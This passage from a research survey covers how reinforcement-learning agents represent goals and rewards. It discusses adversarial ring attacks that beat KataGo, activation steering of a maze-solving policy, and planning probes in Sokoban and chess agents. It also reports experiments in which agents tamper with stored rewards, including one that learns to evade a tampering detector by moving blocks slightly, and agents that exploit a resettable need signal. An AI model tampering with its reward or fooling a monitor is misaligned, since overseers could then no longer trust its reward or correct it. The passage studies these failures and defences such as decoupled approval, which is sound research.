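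KataGo's goal does not seem to be the problem. It loses the ring because it wrongly predicts that the ring will survive. More search helps it detect the danger, as one would expect if it were choosing moves to win. But it still lost 72% of 50 games with about 10 million search steps per move instead of 4,096.

It is less clear which feature of the board misleads the value network. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, which completed the ring in one and broke it in the other. The network's activations were similar up to its 25th layer, but a few channels in the 26th layer differed sharply. KataGo's developer has suggested that the network uses a local rule to determine whether a group is alive, and that this rule works for ordinary groups but fails for large rings. A convolutional network might easily learn such a rule, because each of its filters covers only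 a small area of the board.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether convolution makes Go programs vulnerable to ring attacks. They trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. A retrained opponent still beat it with a ring attack in 78% of games at a high search setting. The transformer may have learned a similar local rule, but convolution cannot be the only cause. They think the remaining cause is probably self-play, in which a program meets only opponents with the same weaknesses.

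In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional and transformer layers, which reduced the ring attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91% of games. They also trained an extra output to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, from −1 for white to 1 for black. In games with rings, the mean squared error of this output fell from 2.58 to 1.07. A network that always answered 0 would have an error of about 1, so the better network was still far from reliable. Ju and colleagues trained both networks on human games, so the results do not show what self-play would produce with the same design.

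Another approach is to add the misjudged positions to training, like the levels with displaced coins in CoinRun. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo became very good at beating the original opponent, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new opponent that built larger, oblong rings. It won 56% of games against a version of KataGo from May 2024, even at a high search setting.

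They also tried much heavier exposure, training the attacker and the defender in turn over nine rounds, with the defender playing 18% of its games against the latest attacker. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers, but a newly trained one used a different kind of ring to beat it in 81% of games at a moderate search setting. At a higher setting, this attacker won only 4%, although the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% at an even higher setting. In CoinRun, agents that had seen coins only in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. The Go networks, by contrast, learned to handle the rings they had met but often failed on new ones, even though human players see only slight differences between the rings.

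## What represents the goal inside a policy network?

A policy makes no prediction that researchers could compare across images, so to identify its goal they must observe its actions or examine its internal activations. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) used both methods to study a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a simulated mouse to cheese.

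The network controlling this mouse has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and its input is a single image of the whole maze. During training, the cheese lay at a random spot in the top right 5 by 5 squares of each maze. When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse goes to it in some mazes and towards the top right corner in others. Occasionally it does neither and stays in a dead end.

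### When the mouse goes for the cheese

To look for a pattern, Mini and colleagues ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside its training region and the route to the cheese split from the route to the corner at a "decision square". The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time.

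They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of reaching the cheese from three distances:

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 d_1 + b_2 d_2 + b_3 d_3)}}$$

Here $d_1$ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner, $d_2$ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and $d_3$ is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. On mazes not used to fit the formula, it predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, which removes more than a third of the wrong guesses. All three weights are negative, so the mouse's predicted chance of reaching the cheese falls as each distance grows.

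The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Dropping it reduced accuracy to 75.9%, while dropping either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. A longer forum post by the same team, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, gives an example. In one maze the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it won't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

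The straight-line distance $d_3$ is the surprising factor, because an agent that maximised discounted reward would consider only the number of steps around the walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby makes the mouse more likely to pursue it. But the two distances are strongly correlated (0.886), and the effect is not consistent across networks. In 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, the weight on $d_3$ was exactly zero for three and positive for one, while the other two weights were negative for all 13.

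Mini and colleagues interpret the pattern as the result of several goals that different situations activate. They argue in a forum post that "go to the corner region" could not be the mouse's only goal, because a mouse with only that goal would often miss the cheese in training. But a single rule might also explain the choices. A mouse that heads for the top right and turns towards any cheese it gets close to would collect nearly all the cheese in training, and in testing it would mostly pick up cheese near the corner. The regression cannot distinguish two competing goals from such a rule.

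### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The team next looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768 activations. The grid roughly matches the layout of the maze, so each activation corresponds to a patch about one and a half squares wide. In channel 55, the activations are positive where the cheese is and negative elsewhere, and when the researchers moved the cheese, the positive activations moved with it. They inspected all 128 channels by eye and found 11 that tracked the cheese this way.

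To test whether these 11 channels influence the mouse, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the channels' activations with those from a second maze. If the channels affect behaviour only through the position of the cheese, the swap should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in different places, the mouse should act as if the cheese were where it is in the second maze.

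Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the choice mainly through the cheese's position, but they must also carry other information, or the 11% would be close to zero.

A broader measurement gave a weaker result. Across every open square in 30 mazes, swapping the chosen channels changed action probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the second maze had its cheese at a random spot and 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. Swapping 11 other channels picked at random changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. As expected, cheese position made a difference only for the chosen channels. But even with the cheese in the same place, swapping these channels affected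 the mouse's behaviour more than swapping random ones, and the researchers admit that the numbers are weaker than their hypothesis would predict. The chosen channels may have a large effect on behaviour in general. The average also includes many squares where the cheese hardly affects the best move.

### Steering with one activation

If the mouse's route depends on where channel 55 is positive, making the channel positive at one position should draw the mouse to the corresponding place in the maze. Mini and colleagues set just one of the 32,768 activations to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on a single maze. The mouse often went to that place and ignored the real cheese.

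To measure how well this worked, they took the cheese out and targeted every open square in turn. There is only one direct path from the start to each square. If it has $t$ steps, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the policy takes the correct action at step $i$, the score is

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

This score is the geometric mean of the probabilities along the path, so long paths don't score lower just for being long. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. On a 10-step path with the same probability at each step, that difference about doubles the chance of following the path without a wrong step, from 1.3% to 2.6%. The mouse can still arrive after a wrong step, so these chances understate how often the edit succeeds.

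Steering worked less well the farther a square lay from the path between the start and the top right corner, but at every distance the edit made the mouse more likely to reach the square. When asked about the largest mazes, one of the researchers guessed, without running the numbers, that the method in the forum post would get the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

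Putting real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also represents cheese in ways they did not find.

### Subtracting the cheese

The team also changed the whole layer at once. They recorded its activations with the mouse at the starting square, first with the cheese in the maze and then without it. The difference between the two is the cheese vector. They then subtracted this same vector wherever the mouse was in the maze. If $A(x)$ stands for the activations with the mouse at square $x$ and $x_0$ is the starting square, the edited activations are

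$$A'(x) = A_{\text{cheese}}(x) - \big[A_{\text{cheese}}(x_0) - A_{\text{no cheese}}(x_0)\big]$$

At the starting square, the subtraction leaves exactly the activations of a maze without cheese, so the result there is trivial. At other squares, the activations also depend on where the mouse is, so the subtraction might not have the same effect. In 100 mazes, the subtraction made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Random numbers of a similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent instead, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance of that size.

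Adding the cheese vector, by contrast, did not make the mouse more likely to seek cheese. One member of the team proposed that the vector controls whether the network detects cheese at a particular spot. Subtracting it would hide the cheese from the network, and adding it would give the network no new information. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in about the same place. The team found that the vector transferred when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect on behaviour as removing the cheese from the image, although in a few it did not.

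Turner, a member of the team, found a second vector, this one for the top-right corner. He opened a passage in a maze so that the mouse could reach the extreme top right, then subtracted the original maze's activations from those of the altered one. Adding the resulting top-right vector drew the mouse to the corner, often in other mazes too. It could also be combined with the cheese vector to make the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner. A vector from a small maze sometimes led the mouse to the middle of a larger one, and adding 20 times the vector ruined the mouse's behaviour.

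Subtracting the top-right vector did not keep the mouse away from the corner, and Turner could not explain why. The idea about hiding cheese might also apply here. If the vector signals an open passage to the extreme corner, adding it makes the network respond as though that passage exists, but subtracting it in a maze without one removes nothing.

Turner repeated the cheese subtraction on the other mice from the same series. It worked on all but one, though less cleanly on some. The exception was the mouse whose cheese had always been in the exact corner square. That mouse never goes out of its way for cheese, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove.

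### Belief or motivation?

Mini and colleagues describe their edits as changing the mouse's goals. A reader of the forum post objected that channel 55 might instead encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief, and a mouse with a false belief about the cheese's location would go to the wrong place even if its goal hadn't changed.

The team gave two replies. The first was that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the whole part of the network that draws the mouse to a place that normally contains cheese. The record of the cheese's position is then one component of the motivation, and any motivation broken down far enough will have parts that look like plain record-keeping. The second was that the channels are not interchangeable. Editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, unlike editing channel 55 or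 88, so each channel may start a slightly different computation that favours cheese under different conditions.

The objector accepted that motivation must be made of simpler parts but doubted that changing beliefs would be enough to control a more capable agent, which might respond to a false belief with a complicated plan that nobody could predict. The objector thought the parts worth calling values were those that would let someone choose what kind of thing the agent does. The team agreed, and said they were more interested in how such circuits are built than in using them for control.

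The edits mostly support the objector's description of the channels. A mouse with an edited activation behaves much like a mouse that sees cheese in that place, and it even ignores the edit in places where it tends to ignore real cheese. Subtracting the cheese vector usually has the same effect as hiding the cheese.

But the edits also show that the position of the cheese affects where the mouse goes, which is part of motivation in the ordinary sense. A policy could detect the cheese without using that information. It would be useful to know whether the mouse trained with cheese only in the corner square has channels like number 55. If it does, detecting cheese and being drawn to it are separate in these networks, and comparing the two mice could show where the attraction comes from.

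Another reader suggested a way to look within one network for the boundary between decoding the image and choosing a route. Subtracting the cheese from the input image erases it, and subtraction at later layers should do the same while the network is still decoding the image. The layer where subtraction stops working would then be where the network has begun to choose. The experiments so far used a single layer, where the subtraction still mostly hides the cheese.

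### From the position of the cheese to "go up"

In a follow-up, another researcher examined the last convolutional layer of the same network, just before the layers that produce the action probabilities. The researcher compared two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the mouse had to go up for the cheese in the first and right in the second. Channel 121 responded very differently to the two. Across several mazes, its activations added up to about 35 when the way to the cheese was up and to between 1 and 11 when it was not. Other channels did the same for other directions.

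These channels behave differently when the cheese is outside its training region. Channel 73 corresponds to "go right". When its total was above 30 at a decision square, the mouse went right 98% of the time, wherever the cheese was. With the cheese in its usual region, going right above that threshold always led to the cheese. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse went right towards the cheese in 33% of all cases above the threshold and right towards the corner in 65%. The later layers seem to treat the channel the same way in both situations, so the error occurs before the signal reaches them.

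The researcher then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so it seldom needs to go up. It found the cheese in 52.3% of mazes with the channel set to zero, compared with 40.1% without the change. This confirms that the channel pushes the mouse upwards. It is weaker evidence that the channel is the source of the corner habit, because weakening any tendency to go up should help the mouse reach cheese at the bottom.

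The follow-up narrows down where in the network the choice between cheese and corner takes place. Channels halfway through the network encode where the cheese is, whether or not the mouse will go there. Channels at the last convolutional layer promote movement in a particular direction, whether it leads to the cheese or to the corner. The computation that favours one destination over the other must lie mostly between these two layers, and nobody has yet described it. It may be spread over many channels. When the researcher silenced 16 important direction channels in one maze, the mouse's action probabilities changed a great deal, but it would still have gone to the cheese.

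### Plans made of squares and directions

The mouse chooses each step from a single image, and none of these experiments tested for a plan. Other agents plan, and a plan might be better evidence of what an agent is trying to bring about. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

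This agent has no built-in planner. Its network has three layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues suspected that it stored two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible value for each. They trained small linear probes to read these facts from each square's 32 activations, and the probes did far better than similar probes given only the board.

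Together, the answers for all the squares form a plan, with lines of arrows that run from boxes to targets. The plan grows forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and sometimes changes when a route turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plan became a better prediction of what the agent later did. The network formed plans even on boards with the agent removed.

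They then tested whether the agent follows the plan by rewriting it. A probe has a list of weights $w_k$ for each answer $k$, and adding that list to the activations $g_{x,y}$ at a square pushes the network towards that answer:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They made 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. In each level, they wrote "never" onto the short route and added an arrow leading into the long route. The edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

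| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, with random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, with random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits varied widely in how often they worked, but the agent clearly uses the plan that the probes decode. In every successful case, the agent changed its route but still finished with all the boxes on targets, whereas the edits to the maze network changed where the mouse went. The edits to the box-pushing agent therefore show how it gets boxes to targets, but not why it pushes them there.

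*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program like AlphaZero. This network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can edit one square at a time (*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, 2025). Jenner and colleagues found that, in difficult tactical positions, editing the activations for squares where pieces would land in later moves had unusually large effects. Some parts of the network pass information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first.

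Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play at a time, so they do not claim that the network compares several lines and picks the best. They also chose positions in which looking ahead was especially useful. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated their analyses on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and concludes that looking ahead still works there but is overridden by learned priors. A network can therefore work out a good line and still play something else, so its internal plan is not a reliable guide to what the agent will do.

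### Looking for the reward

The plans recovered from these networks consist of squares, directions of movement and landing squares, none of which is a reward or a prediction of one. Most of the researchers were looking for moves and positions, so their results are not evidence that the networks lack a representation of reward.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, came closest to looking for a representation of the goal. They analyzed another Sokoban network of the same design and could read its plan without probes, because individual channels represent facts such as "a box here will move right". Of the 96 channels, 59 carry parts of the plan. When the researchers repeatedly erased the memory of these channels, the share of levels the agent solved dropped by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37. Editing the channels directly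 also redirected the agent more reliably than using probes, since probes give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

They also traced how the weights build a plan. Some weights respond to a target by activating the squares next to it, in the direction that would bring a box onto it. Others extend the path one square at a time from both ends. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along the path and erase it. When two routes compete, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other.

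This goes further than the work on the maze network, which found a record of the cheese's position but not what makes the mouse go there. In the Sokoban network, the weights that respond to a target also start a planned path towards it. This link between detecting a target and planning to push a box onto it is the closest thing in these networks to an attraction to the rewarded object.

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the activations in these channels also work as a kind of value function, since they are positive along good paths and negative along bad ones. They compared the activations with the agent's training reward. Each step in Sokoban subtracts 0.1 from the reward, so a path with 20 more steps should be worth 2 less, ignoring discounting. The activations did not reflect this penalty at all. The agent still tends to take short routes, because the network extends each path only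 a few squares at a time and a short path usually connects the box to the target first. The researchers were able to exploit this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

Training with a cost per step therefore taught the agent to prefer short routes, but no number in its plan represents that cost. Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and treat the missing step cost as a harmless difference between its learned goal and the reward. This interpretation assumes that the channels represent values. The same activations also mark where the boxes will go, so a strong activation might mean that a push is good or only that the agent is going to make it.

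The network has a critic, which must account for the penalty on each step to predict reward accurately. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably counts how many squares are active in the plan. If so, lengthening the plan by editing the channels that encode it should lower the critic's estimate even when the board stays the same.

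## What do agents do when reward is visible to them or open to change?

The PPO policies in the CoinRun and maze experiments never receive the reward as an input, so their behaviour can't show whether an agent that could see its reward would pursue it. In other experiments, agents had a score or timer on the screen, received the reward as an input, or could change it.

### Timers and scores on the screen

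Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 47 levels of the side-scrolling game Sonic the Hedgehog and rewarded them for moving further along the level. They used a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that most affect a network's output, to see what the agent relied on. It highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the top left corner, as well as clouds and textures in the background.

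They then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It reached a reward of 5,000 on the training levels, the same reward they trained the ordinary agents to reach. Progress through a familiar level follows much the same course each time, so the agent can infer from the scoreboard roughly where it is and what to do next. When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on 11 new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40.

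A simplified model shows why training does not discourage this. Suppose the agent observes two encodings of the state $s$. The matrix $W_c$ produces one of them in the same way on every level, and $W_\theta$ produces the other in a way that changes from level to level. If $P$ is the best linear rule for choosing an action from $s$, the agent can split its reliance between the two encodings in any proportion $\alpha$:

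$$a = \alpha P W_c^{T}(W_c s) + (1-\alpha) P W_\theta^{T}(W_\theta s) = P s$$

Both matrices preserve all the information in $s$, so $W^{T}W$ is the identity and the action is the same for every $\alpha$. All these policies earn the same reward on a single training level, but only the policy with $\alpha = 1$ is sure to work on a new one. Song and colleagues show that in a one-step version of this problem, gradient descent cannot remove the part of the policy that depends on the level.

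The Sonic agents used the timer as a cue, but this does not mean that they wanted it to rise. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied a display that does rise with reward, the score in Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The score was often as prominent on their trained agent's saliency map as the agent's own figure. They then changed the displayed score by resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with a random number at the same intervals, fixing it for the whole game, or making it count down from 3,000.

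All four changes affected the agent's reward over the first 1,000 steps, usually because it died earlier. The policy therefore responds to the score, but the score stayed about as prominent on the saliency map as before, and changes in its prominence were at most weakly correlated with changes in reward. The saliency map alone would not have shown which changes mattered. The researchers also surveyed 46 claims in other papers that were based on saliency maps and found that only three came with further experimental evidence.

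Atrey and colleagues considered two explanations for the score's prominence. The agent might have learned to associate a rising score with reward, or it might use the score to look up its next move, since Amidar is deterministic. The results fit neither explanation well. Of the changes to the score, resets and random numbers were the ones that degraded play. But an agent that looked up its moves by score should also struggle with a fixed score, and one that responded to a rising score should struggle with a countdown. Sudden jumps in the score may simply disrupt the network.

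Neither study gave the agent a way to raise the display without earning reward, so neither tested whether it would do so. The mouse that chased the keys in its inventory display came closer to such a choice, but that display does not rise with reward.

### Following a partner into penalties

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that receives its past reward as an observation. In a 3D world with obstacles, the agent must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. It gains reward for reaching the correct next sphere and loses reward for reaching a wrong one. During training, an expert partner often showed it the right order, then disappeared partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the route once it was alone.

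In the test, the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a very bad order. The agent kept following it and collected one penalty after another, although each penalty appeared in its input. Its score was far below that of an agent that moved at random, which would usually end an episode with 0 or 1. The agent still steered around obstacles competently, whereas it got stuck when the researchers instead turned its view upside down, so the loss of reward with the bad partner was not a general breakdown.

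Seeing the reward was therefore not enough to make the agent pursue it. However, the agent had little reason to learn to check its reward while following someone, because every partner in training was right and copying never led to a run of penalties. The developers had also trained the agent to predict its partner's relative position, so that it would attend to the partner. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, lists this attentional bias among the ingredients the agent needed to learn from demonstrations.

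The agent may still use the reward input in other situations. Some training episodes had no partner, and in those the agent could learn about the correct order from the penalties. An experimenter could test this by leaving the trained agent alone and showing it false penalties at the right spheres. If it changed course, that would mean it uses the reward input when alone but ignores it when it has a partner to follow. The developers suggested training with a wider range of partners, so that the agent learns which ones to copy.

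### Agents that need to see past rewards

Other methods train agents that need to see their past rewards. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a network with memory on many tasks. At each step, the network receives the observation, its previous action, the resulting reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It keeps its memory across several episodes of the same task. Ordinary reinforcement learning slowly adjusts the weights, while the network's changing activations let it adapt to a new task within a few episodes.

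The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why the RL² network learns to explore. Training maximises the total reward over a block of $K$ episodes, so the network gets more reward if it quickly finds out what the current task rewards and uses that knowledge in the remaining episodes. After training, it performed about as well on new small-scale tasks as human-designed algorithms with mathematical guarantees.

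An invented example shows how this differs from the training with an expert. In each block of ten presses, one of two buttons pays 1 and the other pays nothing, with the paying button chosen at random for each block. On average, a policy that ignores past reward earns 5 per block, while a policy that stays with a button that paid and switches after a press that didn't earns 9.5. Training therefore strongly favours using the reward input. If an expert always pressed the paying button first, an agent that copied it would earn 10 without using the reward input.

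An RL² agent's behaviour depends on the reward number it sees, but this does not show whether it values the number itself, because the number is also evidence about which button works. In training, a policy that uses high numbers as evidence of a good button would press the same buttons as one that seeks high numbers for their own sake. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need to offer a choice between a button that gives actual reward and one that only changes the displayed number. The test would work only if the agent could detect the difference, which it could not do if the displayed number were its only information about reward.

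### The "drug" fruit in Snake

Studies of agents that can change their reward need to distinguish tampering with a reward from collecting one that the designer provided. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) added a "drug" fruit to the game Snake. An ordinary seed gives a reward of 20 and makes the snake one square longer. The drug gives $k$ times as much reward but lengthens the snake by $u$ squares, and a longer snake is more likely to hit itself. The researchers call this a model of wireheading, in which an agent stimulates its own reward mechanism.

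However, the reward for the drug is part of the game's rules, so eating the drug does not interfere with the reward process. The agents also used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each state and action, rather than neural networks. Agents trained with a drug worth 1.5 or 6 times as much as a seed ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant. They scored worse than agents whose drug had no effect.

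The paper derives a condition under which addiction should certainly appear. For a board with $n^2$ squares, a starting length $L_0$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, it is

$$\frac{k-1}{\gamma} > n^2 - L_0$$

Behzadan and colleagues say that their strongest drug, with $k = 6$, satisfies this condition. But with their values of $\gamma = 0.9$, $n = 8$ and $L_0 = 4$, the left side is about 5.6 and the right side is 60. The experiment therefore does not test the condition. It shows that a large immediate reward can lead a simple learner to play poorly over the long term, which is a different problem from valuing the reward signal.

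### Reward stored in movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a 3D environment in which an agent can physically tamper with its reward. The program stores each reward as the distance between two blocks in the agent's room, and the learning algorithm reads the reward only from that distance. The program repositions one of the blocks at each step, so pushing that block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other corrupts the current reading and all later ones.

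Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several agents on the main task in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. In this task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored reading was ever off by more than 10. They separately measured the true return, which is the value of the apples collected.

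| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |
| Rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

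The agent that learned from the blocks went straight to them, carried them to new positions and ignored the apples. The 6% for the agent with secure rewards is a baseline for accidents, since moving the blocks could not benefit it. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell deliberate tampering from a failure to leave the blocks alone, and they recommend comparing both tampering and performance with such a baseline. The gap here is far too large to be accidental, even though the standard agents' tampering rate varied by 20% across three seeds.

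The tampering detector, a separate neural network, reduced the agent's reward when it detected tampering and ended the episode when it was more than 50% confident. It had worked well on an agent trained without it, but the agent trained with it learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, that agent tampered and avoided early termination.

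The agents trained on approval received a score for each action from a network that stood in for a human supervisor. The score already reflected the action's long-term consequences, so the agents learned to maximise only the next score. They mostly collected apples. They picked up a block when their route brought them next to one, but did not go looking for blocks, since training gave them no credit for creating a later opportunity to tamper.

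Decoupled approval removes the remaining advantage of tampering. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks for approval of the other, $k$. Training then adjusts the probability of $k$. If tampering adds the same amount $c$ to the score of any action, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k)\big]$$

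Here $\delta(k)$ is the true approval and $\pi$ is the policy in the current state. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1, so the corruption has no effect on average. Separating $c$ from the rest works only because $a$, which causes the corruption, is independent of $k$.

Suppose an agent collects an apple half the time and moves a block the other half. True approval is 1 for collecting the apple and 0 for moving the block, but moving the block also adds 10 to the score. Under ordinary approval, moving the block scores 10 and collecting the apple scores 1. Under decoupled approval, both get an extra 5 on average, so the apple scores 6, the block scores 5, and training favours the apple.

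These agents played in rooms with the same kinds of blocks and apples. Whether they learned to handle the blocks depended largely on which actions training credited with the corrupted readings. We would expect this if agents learn to tamper as they learn any other rewarded behaviour, without first having to value a high reading.

### A need that the agent can reset

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether agents would exploit a signal that can pay only a limited amount. PPO agents played two small grid games in which they had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal or pick up a ball. They also had three "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. The agent observes the needs as numbers $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ between 0 and 1, which grow over time and fall when it does the corresponding thing. Their combined strength is $D = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2$,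 and at each step the agent receives $D_t - D_{t+1}$ on top of the task reward. The payments over an episode of $T$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75$$

because every need starts at 0.5. In some runs, Metoyer added an action that reset all three needs to zero. Using it at the start collects the full 0.75. After that, the agent can only win back what it loses as the needs grow again. If each need grows to 0.1, for example, the agent loses 0.03 along the way and regains 0.03 with the next reset. An agent that also solves the task earns much more, with a discounted return of at least 1.46 on every layout tested.

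Yet in the first game, only 2 of 80 agents with the reset action learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In the second, none of the 20 agents with the action learned the task, while all 20 without it did. The agents that failed kept their needs low and earned a discounted return of about 0.7, less than half of what was available.

They had not learned to tamper efficiently either. Their choices were close to random. They used the reset on 6% to 27% of steps, compared with 14% for a purely random policy, and used it more when the needs grew faster. Metoyer concludes that PPO failed to learn the task and left the policy diffuse, which is more cautious than saying that it learned to tamper. The agents were not maximising the reward signal, because a policy that did so would have reset its needs once or twice and then solved the task.

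More agents solved the task when resetting their needs carried a penalty. In one version of the first game, 1 of 20 agents solved it with no penalty, 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01 per reset, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1 or 1. Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 agents would succeed at 0.1. At that penalty, seven of the 20 still reset their needs at least once per episode, but this no longer prevented them from learning the task.

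A possible explanation, which Metoyer did not test, is that an agent acting almost at random already resets its needs often enough to collect most of the available relief. Each reset gives a reward immediately, whereas the goal gives one rarely, and PPO's rescaling of advantages within each batch may let the frequent rewards outweigh the rare one. Most agents reached the goal by chance early in training. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had first learned to reach it regularly.

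Some agents without the reset action learned another unprofitable habit. When needs grew quickly, they repeatedly picked up and dropped the key, because each pickup relieved one need. At a growth rate of 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 agents did this in the first game. At a faster rate, agents with this habit lost more than 1 point per episode from their needs, because the other two needs stayed near their maximum. They had learned to repeat a rewarded event at the expense of total reward. No agent learned the habit when Metoyer turned off the rescaling of advantages, and it did not persist in the second game.

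### Tampering on the first opportunity

In REALab and in Metoyer's experiments, agents could tamper throughout training, so they could do it by accident, receive more reward and become more likely to do it again. An agent acting at random in Metoyer's first game resets its needs about 91 times per full episode, which gives PPO many resets to reinforce.

An agent that pursued the reward signal at the first opportunity would tamper with it before training had ever rewarded tampering. To test for this in REALab, researchers could fix the blocks to the floor during training, then freeze the network's weights and release the blocks. An agent that had learned only to collect apples should keep collecting them, while one that had learned to seek high readings, and could work out how the blocks produce them, should go to the blocks. The researchers would also need to release similar blocks that store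 nothing, since an agent might approach any loose object.

An agent that fails this test might still value the signal but not understand what the blocks do. The difficulty of tampering also matters. With seven possible actions, a random policy completes a particular sequence of five about once in 17,000 attempts, often enough for training to find and reinforce it, but a particular sequence of twelve only about once in 14 billion. If an agent reliably produced such a long, unrewarded sequence at its first opportunity, it would be hard to explain that as accidental discovery.

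Agents with memory, like those trained with RL², fall in between. Such an agent could move a block once by accident, see the reading rise and keep moving the block, without any change to its weights. It would resemble the agent in the magic-box thought experiment, which tries the sheet of paper once and then acts on the result. But because training had taught it to repeat whatever raised the reward input, researchers would still have to determine whether the agent was seeking a high reading or treating the reading as evidence that it was doing the task well.

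The misleading-partner experiment is the closest of these studies to a first-opportunity test, because the agent had not trained with a bad partner and its weights did not change. The agent could have improved the reward it saw if it had stopped following its partner, but it kept following. The experiment tests whether an agent will give up a habit to protect its visible reward, which requires less of the agent than tampering does. Language models allow more direct tests, because they can read a description of how their reward works before they have ever interfered with it.

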